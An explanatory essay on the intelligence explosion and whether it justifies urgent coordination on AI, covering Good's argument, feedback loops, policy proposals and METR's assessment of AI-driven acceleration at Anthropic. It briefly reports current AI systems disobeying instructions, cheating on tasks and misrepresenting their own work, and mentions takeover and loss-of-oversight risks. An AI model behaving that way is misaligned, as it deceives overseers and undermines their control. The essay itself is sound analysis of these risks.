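# The intelligence explosion as a premise for urgent coordination on AI

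## What an intelligence explosion is and where the idea comes from

An intelligence explosion is an acceleration, driven by artificial intelligence (AI), that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Building AI is intellectual work, and AI systems are getting better at intellectual work, so they may eventually do much of the building, with each system helping to make a better successor. Researchers disagree about whether this would speed up progress enormously, modestly or only for a while. The disagreement matters outside the field because many people who want companies and states to agree on limits to AI now rather than later base their case on the possibility of an intelligence explosion.

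### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The usual term today is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

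The passage leaves implicit that the better machine is also better at design, so it can repeat the process. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes this step explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), where a first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is more capable than the last, including at AI research.

But these steps don't establish how fast machines would improve. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% better, the next is 5% better than that, and each later gain is half the one before. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good describes, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Or suppose the gains stay large but every round takes a decade. Good's premises are compatible with both cases, so his "unquestionably" is too strong. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each round adds and on what Ord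 calls the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the successor it helped to build.

Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage almost always drop that clause.

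### What there is to automate

Good pictured one machine designing another. In practice the designers are frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models are large networks of adjustable numbers. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of text and other data, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly each time the model predicts wrongly. This takes about three months for a leading model, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. In a shorter phase called post-training, the developer then has the model attempt tasks and reinforces the behaviour that succeeds.

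Developers do a lot of trial and error around these runs, since nobody can tell from theory alone which training method or mix of data will work best. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work between two kinds of staff. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve scarce computing time. Research engineers write the code, monitor experiments for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and build the simulated environments and datasets that models learn from. Almost all of this work happens on a computer, which makes it a candidate for automation. So far AI helps most with the engineering. One employee of a frontier developer told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate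 around a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have built himself.

Some parts of the process do not speed up when the thinking does. Chips have to be made, and an experiment has to run before a human or an AI can learn from it. A bottleneck is an input or step that AI cannot speed up and that therefore limits the whole process.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, gives a rough measure of "a year of progress" by multiplying three trends. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. The product is a little over 11, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for how well the software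 uses it. The measure is crude because, as the report acknowledges, nobody can say with confidence how effective compute translates into ability.

### Four different things

Talk of AI "improving itself" can refer to at least four things, and arguments about the future often slide from one to another.

In AI assistance, a researcher asks a model to write a test or find a bug, then decides what to do with the result. Toner and colleagues report that some observers see this as the beginnings of Good's loop, while others consider it about as significant as the move from paper to spreadsheets. In full automation, AI systems drive the entire research process, including the choice of what to investigate. The automation of AI research is a matter of degree between these two, measured by the share of the work of designing, training and testing AI that AI systems do themselves. Usage varies, and Toner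 and colleagues apply "automated" to any use of AI that accelerates AI research, so a claim that a company has automated its research means little unless one knows the share.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The term applies whether or not progress explodes. Ord uses it very broadly, to include loops in which people still do nearly all the work, and AIs that build entirely new systems as well as those that rewrite their own files. In this sense, frontier developers already practise a weak form of it, because they use their best models to help make the next ones.

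An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is a rate of progress that such a loop might or might not reach. Full automation would not guarantee it, because AI systems could take over every research task and still hit diminishing returns. An explosion also need not last. It is a stronger claim that the acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

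A laboratory whose AI tools double its pace once, after which the pace stays constant, has AI assistance. It also has recursive self-improvement in Ord's sense if the staff use each generation of tools to build the next. It does not have an intelligence explosion, because two years of progress still take a year. The boundary is not sharp, though. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from a careers-advice charity, cites an estimate by Davidson that automated research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly ten. Three years in one is near the edge of "years into months", while ten is well inside it.

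An AI system could speed up the making of its successor, and the successor could do the same, before the easy gains run out and the loop fades. Ord counts this as recursive self-improvement too, but whether it is an explosion depends on how much those two rounds delivered. In one scenario Forethought considers plausible, a rapid burst of software progress stalls after a roughly thousandfold gain in effective compute. At the tenfold yearly rate of Genewein and colleagues, that gain would take three years. If it arrived within a few months, it would be an intelligence explosion, though a brief one. So even if the loop must eventually fade, institutions may or may not have time to react.

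The hardest case is a growing number of AI workers, none of them cleverer than the last. 80,000 Hours give an example in which 10 million digital workers become about 270 million within a year, and they use "intelligence explosion" for a vast human-level workforce as well as for superintelligence. Ord would call it a labour explosion, and he notes that several recent mathematical models describe only this. Whether AI progress has accelerated depends on where the extra workers come from. If a company buys more chips at the usual rate, progress has not accelerated, however many workers it adds. If AI researchers improve the software so fast that the same chips run 27 times as many workers a year later, about three years of efficiency gains have arrived in one, which is again the borderline speed. Good's conclusion would still not follow, because none of these machines is more intelligent than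 a person.

### Three feedback loops

Better software, better chips and more chips each raise effective compute, and each could become its own feedback loop once AI does the work behind it. Forethought separates the loops as follows. The last column gives the odds that progress accelerates after full automation, when the loop in that row runs together with those above it.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Room before physical limits | Odds of acceleration |
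|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About 3 months to train a model | About a trillionfold | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at semiconductor firms | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About a millionfold | About 75% |
| Chip production | Building, supplying and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About a hundred-thousandfold on Earth's energy | About 90% |

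Forethought itself describes these numbers as very rough, and the odds set aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The software loop is the fastest because nothing physical has to change between rounds. Developers can use a new training method on the next model with the chips they already have, and some post-training improvements don't require a new three-month training run. The software loop is also likely to start first, because AI developers own the data and workflows they would be automating. Much chip-making knowledge, by contrast, passes from master to apprentice inside other companies, and automating chip production would require advanced robots. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and methods alone, while the number of chips stays roughly constant.

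80,000 Hours expect even this loop to take months, because experiments and training runs take time. They say few people now think an overnight leap is plausible, though early speculation included one. People who consider the loops through hardware and robots the important ones expect a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

The table complicates the argument for urgency because the explosion that would leave the least time to respond is also the one Forethought considers least likely. Forethought gives it roughly even odds, conditional on full automation. The version that almost certainly accelerates might begin at about the pace of 2020 to 2024. The loops also differ in who would have to join an agreement. Forethought expects a software explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms, while one that needs factories would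 involve the semiconductor countries and perhaps China and the Gulf states.

### From Good to 2026

Good had the idea well before 1965, and he worried about the pace from the start. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, imagined having a machine that cost perhaps $100 million work on designing a better one, and wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many. He therefore welcomed AI research on ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explained "explosive" as far faster than ever before in any science. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He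 guessed that the date would be 1978.

Good nonetheless opened the 1965 paper by writing that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Barrat found a later biographical note, from 1998, in which Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his writings also contain the wish for more time, the call for international control, the case for haste and the fear of a race.

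Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of AI, supplied the mathematics. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed milestones for the field, among them a self-improving AI, which his estimates place somewhere between 1991 and 2045. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of hyperbolic growth from AI self-improvement, that is, growth whose rate rises along with the thing that is growing, so that on paper the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. (Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to be real.)

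In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally. MIRI's announcement of his 93-page report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), presents it as the description of an open problem. Yudkowsky framed the problem as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much additional thinking one gets by using thought to make better thinkers. Current attempts to estimate the returns to AI research address a version of this question. A year later the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a much wider public with his book *Superintelligence*, which distinguished several forms that superintelligence might take. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* presents his account alongside Good's passage, including the "docile" clause that is usually omitted.

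By 2026 frontier developers were planning around the idea. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, a stricter standard than Good's, which required only that it surpass any one person. They also expect frictions to slow progress at some point, though nobody yet knows when, and they recommend tracking quantitatively how far automation has gone.

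The discussion now includes government officials, who met academics, forecasters and staff of frontier developers at the July 2025 workshop behind the report by Toner and colleagues. Participants differed widely on how likely an intelligence explosion is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that the possibility warrants preparation now.

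## The argument from an intelligence explosion to urgent coordination

Someone can think an intelligence explosion possible, and worth preparing for, without wanting companies and states to agree on limits now. It takes several more steps to get there. Advocates rarely write all of them out, but the full argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will soon do most or all AI research.
2. Progress in AI will then accelerate sharply.
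3. The result will outrun the institutions that keep AI, and the people who own it, in check.
4. Measures taken before the acceleration work much better than measures taken during it.
5. Competition stops any one company or state from acting alone.
6. An agreement is feasible and would cost less than it saves.

Therefore companies and states should coordinate now.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger but don't by themselves give a reason to act early or together. The urgency comes from premise 4, because if measures worked just as well after progress had accelerated sharply, it would make sense to wait for better evidence. The need for an agreement comes from premise 5, because without competition a worried company could slow down on its own. Premise 6 must also hold, since a remedy can be unworkable or worse than the problem.

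Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This shows only that acting alone would gain little time. If progress accelerates as sharply as premise 2 claims, even six months could matter a great deal, so premises 2 and 5 are slightly in tension.

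The list also leaves out what anyone would do with the extra time an agreement provides. Delay postpones medical cures and the other benefits of better AI, so it is worthwhile only if someone uses the time, for instance to work out how to keep AI systems under control.

### Chan and colleagues' version

The fullest recent statement appeared on 28 September 2026. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that governments should urgently prepare for an explosion driven by software. ("R&D" is research and development.)

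The 22 authors are an unusual mix of academics, AI company staff and policy researchers. Alan Chan works at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, and Christoph Winter and Sören Mindermann work at a Cambridge programme on AI science and policy. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto are among the founders of modern machine learning. Four more hold senior posts at AI companies: Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Dawn Song of Berkeley is also a vice president at Meta. The economist Anton Korinek works at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Hilary Greaves is a philosopher at Oxford, where Philip Torr and Ben Bariach also work. Thore Graepel, Sheila McIlraith and Jeff Clune are at other universities, and Samuel Hammond, Sam Manning, Girish Sastry, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson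 come from policy and research organisations.

*The window for action may close* has company scientists among its authors, all of whom wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026). The company scientists can see evidence that outsiders can't, but their employers also gain if people believe that AI is about to become this powerful. Davidson, who is also an author, led the Forethought work that gave a software explosion roughly even odds, so Forethought's agreement with the paper is not independent confirmation.

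The authors' confidence varies a lot from premise to premise. They are surest about automation (premise 1), and expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years. They make a weaker claim about full automation in that time, asking readers to take the possibility seriously. They also concede that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work.

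They are far more careful about sharp acceleration (premise 2). They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. This is a weak claim, because a pathway can be coherent and still improbable. They describe the evidence on whether a chip shortage would stop the process as mixed, and they have no direct evidence on slow steps such as long training runs. They also do not think the explosion has started, because the gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold.

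They also say only that institutions could be overwhelmed (premise 3). Dangerous capabilities could arrive before society adapts, people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems as they take less part in building them, and a state could turn a modest military advantage into one large enough to override every rival. But they also point out that AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, that physical experiments and supply chains take time, and that rivals might copy new capabilities quickly enough to preserve a balance.

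Unlike the premises before it, premise 4 is stated without hedging. Progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking, the authors write, so governments have to prepare in advance. On their central estimates, and if no other bottleneck appears, progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. If it stayed at that pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace. The paper ends with the line "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The "may" allows for the chance that acceleration is milder or briefer than this. It also has to allow for uncertainty about when an explosion has begun, since the authors admit they have no precise way to tell.

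Premises 5 and 6 get much less attention. Chan and colleagues mention competitive pressure mainly as a reason to prepare ways to verify compliance with any future agreement. They ask governments to fund verification research that might make an agreement feasible, but they don't claim that one is feasible today. They also warn that a badly designed control could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

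The paper therefore stops short of calling for immediate limits. It recommends that governments find out how far automation has gone, develop the means to slow it, and help society adapt, with stronger measures ready for use as evidence comes in. GovAI's summary of the paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, likewise recommends agreements to pace progress "if needed". The case for putting limits in force this year requires further argument.

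### Prohibition, pacing and transparency

Advocates of prohibition want states to ban the development of superintelligence until they know how to make it safe. They worry more about the finished system than about how quickly it is built. Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, before they build superintelligence. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable on any timetable. In their case for a ban, automated AI research is only "one accelerating factor". Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban in the magazine Persuasion without appealing to an intelligence explosion.

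The blogger Scott Alexander assumes just as little in arguing that AI is dangerous. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, a reply to the psychologist, he assumes only that models keep getting more intelligent and at some point exceed human intelligence, however quickly or slowly that happens.

The ban would therefore still have a reason, and even a deadline, if sharp acceleration never came. Scher and colleagues note that as algorithms improve, the clusters of chips that inspectors would have to watch shrink by about two-thirds a year. After five years, a cluster less than a two-hundredth of the size would do the same job. Miotti also writes that the window to act is closing, by which he means that within a few years the resources needed might be too small to monitor. For Chan and colleagues, the window closes because progress outruns lawmakers, perhaps within months. Evidence against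 an explosion would suggest that lawmakers have more time than Chan and colleagues fear, but it would not change Miotti's deadline.

Scher and colleagues think automated AI research matters even without an intelligence explosion. They want to halt AI development before AI can do much of this research, because such a system could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for limits on hardware. Inspectors would then have to control the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

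The case for prohibition depends most on an extreme form of premise 3, in which nobody could control superintelligence, and on premise 6, since a halt that might last decades would require great sacrifices. Slower progress would weaken the case in one respect, because alignment researchers would have more years to catch up and waiting to impose a halt would look more reasonable. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so anyone who plans to stop just in time could easily stop too late.

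Speed matters much more to the argument of those who advocate pacing, or limiting how fast capabilities grow. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this case in three public lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Whether that follows depends on how soon the acceleration comes and how long it takes to put that security and governance in place.

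Without a sharp acceleration, governments could develop ways to slow AI down while development continued at its usual pace. Most of the case for slowing down *today* would disappear, but some would remain, because Christiano also argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, which would be a problem at any speed. The usual pace is also fast. By Genewein and colleagues' measure, effective compute already rises about tenfold a year.

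Technology could also develop very rapidly without an explosion in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect this even if no software feedback loop appears, computing power stops growing, and algorithms improve more slowly than before. If they are right, institutions could fall behind (premise 3) even if premise 2 is false. Advocates of pacing would then need to show that limits on AI are the right response to rapid change in other technologies, which is a different argument from Christiano's.

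Advocates of transparency want developers to tell governments and outside auditors how much of their AI research AI now does, how fast capabilities are growing and what goes wrong. Their argument requires only that an intelligence explosion be a serious possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, argued along these lines in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the institute warned that AI's role in building AI could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027, but acknowledged that it did not know when this would happen or how large the effect would be.

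The institute's case barely depends on premise 2. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and the errors they miss may affect the next generation of models. This can happen even if AI research is only partly automated and progresses at an ordinary pace. Competition also matters less, because a government can require reports from companies on its own territory without a treaty. Those reports are also one of the few ways to find out whether premise 2 is true.

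The drawback of requiring only transparency is that, if an intelligence explosion did come, a government would receive detailed reports about it but have no rules in place to slow it.

### Likely, or likely enough to prepare for

The claim that an intelligence explosion will probably happen is different from the claim that it is probable enough to justify a particular measure. How probable it must be depends on the measure. Let p be the probability of an explosion that outruns institutions. If a measure imposes a loss C whether or not that happens, and prevents a loss H if it does, the measure is worth taking when p × H > C, or p > C/H.

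For illustration, suppose someone gives premise 1 a 70% chance, premise 2 a 70% chance if premise 1 is true, and premise 3 a 70% chance if both are. Multiplying these gives about 34%, so she thinks such an explosion probably won't happen. She should still support a reporting rule that would prevent harm worth a hundred times its cost, because its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of an explosion is above 1%. She should oppose a slowdown that would prevent harm worth only twice its cost, because that would require a chance above 50%. Her position is consistent, but in a public argument each side would probably count her as an opponent.

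Critics mostly attack the claim that an explosion is likely. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes researchers as divided on the question, with many rejecting the idea entirely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports several of the critics' reasons. Recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that may not continue, results on simulated tests can be hard to replicate in real-world data, and better AI researchers may not be enough to produce exponential danger. Chan and colleagues could accept much of this and keep their recommendations, since they claimed only that an explosion is possible, though critics may feel that the dispute was always about a stronger claim.

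Advocates are partly to blame for that, because some do make the stronger claim. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, said in the autumn of 2026 that the explosion now seemed set to happen in 2027. News reports can also blur the difference. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first reports Chan and colleagues as saying that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, and later reports that they consider one far from certain.

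The probability of an intelligence explosion often gets mixed up with the probability of an AI catastrophe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Hinton as calling a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Someone could accept that estimate without expecting an intelligence explosion. Christiano's figure of roughly 50% is for an AI takeover if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He adds that there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past cases from which to derive such a number.

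Even when the harm is extinction, advocates of measures that require large sacrifices need evidence that the danger is more than a bare possibility and that their remedy would reduce it. Extinction makes H so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any sacrifice, but the same reasoning would support drastic measures against every catastrophe anyone can describe, including a permanent tyranny built on the powers that governments had taken to control AI.

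That evidence is currently thin and partly secret. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI used a similar metric on its own models and found only a small increase. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying it could help competitors speed up their research. Competition, which is supposed to make an agreement necessary, is also making it harder to find out whether progress is accelerating.

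## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Researchers can already test parts of the first two premises. If AI will soon do most AI research, it should be doing a growing share of it now, and if progress will then accelerate sharply, some acceleration may already be visible. But AI could take over much of the work without speeding up progress, if the slowest steps are ones it doesn't do, and progress could speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as labs hiring more researchers.

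### The share of the work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic added an index that grades its AI research work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely on its own). At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached full autonomy in any area.

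In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

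Both companies are assessing their own work. Anthropic acknowledges that developers have no standard method for such counts, and that using AI to assess work done by AI carries risks. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to attribute to sloppy grading, unless the grading changed. But these percentages don't show how much AI speeds up research, since the quarter of the work that Claude leads may consist of the quicker tasks.

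### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, asked how much more research that implies.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spending 20 on writing code and 20 on everything else, such as choosing what to test, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes her coding eight times as fast and each project needs as much code as before, a week's coding takes 2.5 hours. The rest still takes 20, so she finishes 40 hours' work in 22.5, which makes her about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time, she would only be twice as fast, because the other 20 hours would remain.

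This can't be quite what happened at Anthropic, though. If each project needs the same amount of code as before, a researcher who at most doubles her pace produces at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, so they must be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, perhaps to try more variants of an idea. Kwa therefore let extra code make up for some of the other work. In his simplest model, where coding and other work each take half the time, research output is the square root of the product of code and other work. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, each person produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

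Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work, and the result hardly changed. If code is a poor substitute, staff can only have increased their code output eightfold by coding vastly faster, which also frees many hours for the rest of the job. If it is a good substitute, they have moved most of their time into coding, so their output per hour of coding has risen less than eightfold.

Research also requires chips to run experiments, and speeding up researchers doesn't increase the number of chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is proportional to the researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. By this rule, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher makes research about 1.8 times as fast.

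All this assumes that the average new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is doubtful. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the true figure is 1.8, near the middle of that range, the same formulas give a pace about 1.5 times as fast. Nate Rush, who disagrees with Kwa, points out that if AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same work and about half of its code has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The pace would then be only about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely, and still guesses that coding agents have multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5.

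### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Kwa used the amount of help AI gives to estimate how fast research should go. The best evidence of how fast it actually goes comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing power used in training, records of efficiency gains, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up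 the Teams Building AI*.

METR concluded, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR would ordinarily find a large acceleration surprising, because new gains get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably to double the pace. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that the acceleration had happened, though they still disagree among themselves.

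### From test scores to a rate of progress

Individual tests are poor measures of AI progress over several years, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly and the scores stop rising. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each test's difficulty and each AI model's capability on a single scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index.

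METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the scores give different estimates.

| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| METR's alternative analyses, lowest to highest | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's estimate without its newest internal models | 1.7 times |
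| METR's analysis with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Ord's reading, which allows for a one-off jump | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval accounts for the scatter of the scores but not for every choice in the analysis, such as where to put the bend. An analyst who picks the date that gives the sharpest bend after seeing the data will tend to find one even when the points scatter around a single straight line. Epoch AI guards against this in its own work on whether AI has accelerated by fitting several shapes to the same data, including a straight line, a line with one break and several smooth curves. It accepts a break only if the fit improves enough to justify the added complexity.

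There is some reason to choose October 2025, because Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at a time around then. METR also varied the statistical method, the set of tests and the set of models. According to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, nearly every version still came out at around twice as fast, so the 1.1 at the bottom of the range is an outlier.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher number to newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of them, which METR knows as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Including them let METR capture the most recent progress,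 but outsiders can't test them. Mixing released and unreleased models also requires consistent dates, because companies often hold a finished model for months before releasing it. A graph that dated old models by release and new ones by the end of training would make recent progress look faster than it was.

Toby Ord has raised the strongest objection to the slope itself. Mythos, the model that Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, came out of a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, now rises by 14, and got a single 5-point boost from Mythos, the year's total would be 19, and the pace would seem to have nearly doubled. But the next year's rise would be 14 unless there was another jump. After allowing for such a jump, Ord estimates that the index is rising 1.4 times as fast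 as before.

The blogger thezvi thinks that the released models alone could support the view that nothing changed apart from the jump, but that the newer internal models rule it out because they keep improving after Mythos. This answers the claim that there was no acceleration, but a handful of models from a few months probably can't settle whether the pace rose 1.4-fold or 1.9-fold.

The other 1.4 in the table comes from including models from all developers, which made Anthropic's speed-up look smaller. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later speed-up was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores misleading. The first explanation would weaken the case for premise 2, because a company catching up can copy what others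 have shown to work, which the leader can't do.

The index relies on tasks with answers that a program or an examiner can check, and METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. AI systems learn such tasks most easily because training can reward correct answers automatically. Nobody knows whether messier work, such as deciding which line of research to abandon, has improved at the same rate. The index can also underestimate the acceleration. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's mathematics scores have not begun rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

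METR has the same difficulty when it tests public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI proposed tracking progress instead by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). Perplexity depends less on the choice of test questions, but a model that predicts text better is not necessarily a better researcher by the same amount.

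### Whether AI is the cause

Even a perfect measurement of the bend would not establish its cause. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, is confident that it can rule out the most obvious candidate, an acceleration in the growth of that compute. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but it also did so before October 2025. The old slope therefore already includes the effect of steady growth, and only faster growth could make the line steeper.

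New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that they can explain why it has lasted. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old rate. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old rate and AI's share is still 80%, AI adds about a third of the old rate.

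The 80% figure is the least certain number in the assessment. METR calls it substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when progress first sped up. Consistent with this, when Anthropic described Mythos in April 2026, it put the acceleration due to AI well short of a sustained doubling. AI may therefore have done more to sustain the speed-up than to start it.

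Staff at Anthropic give far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those with the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had estimated half that. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. Even if each researcher did work 12 times as fast, the overall pace would be a little under four times as fast under Greenblatt's rule.

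People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Unlike Anthropic's staff, they were new to the tools, which have since improved greatly. But staff who report twelvefold gains may also be overestimating. METR (2026) had already objected in May to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing may have influenced the answers.

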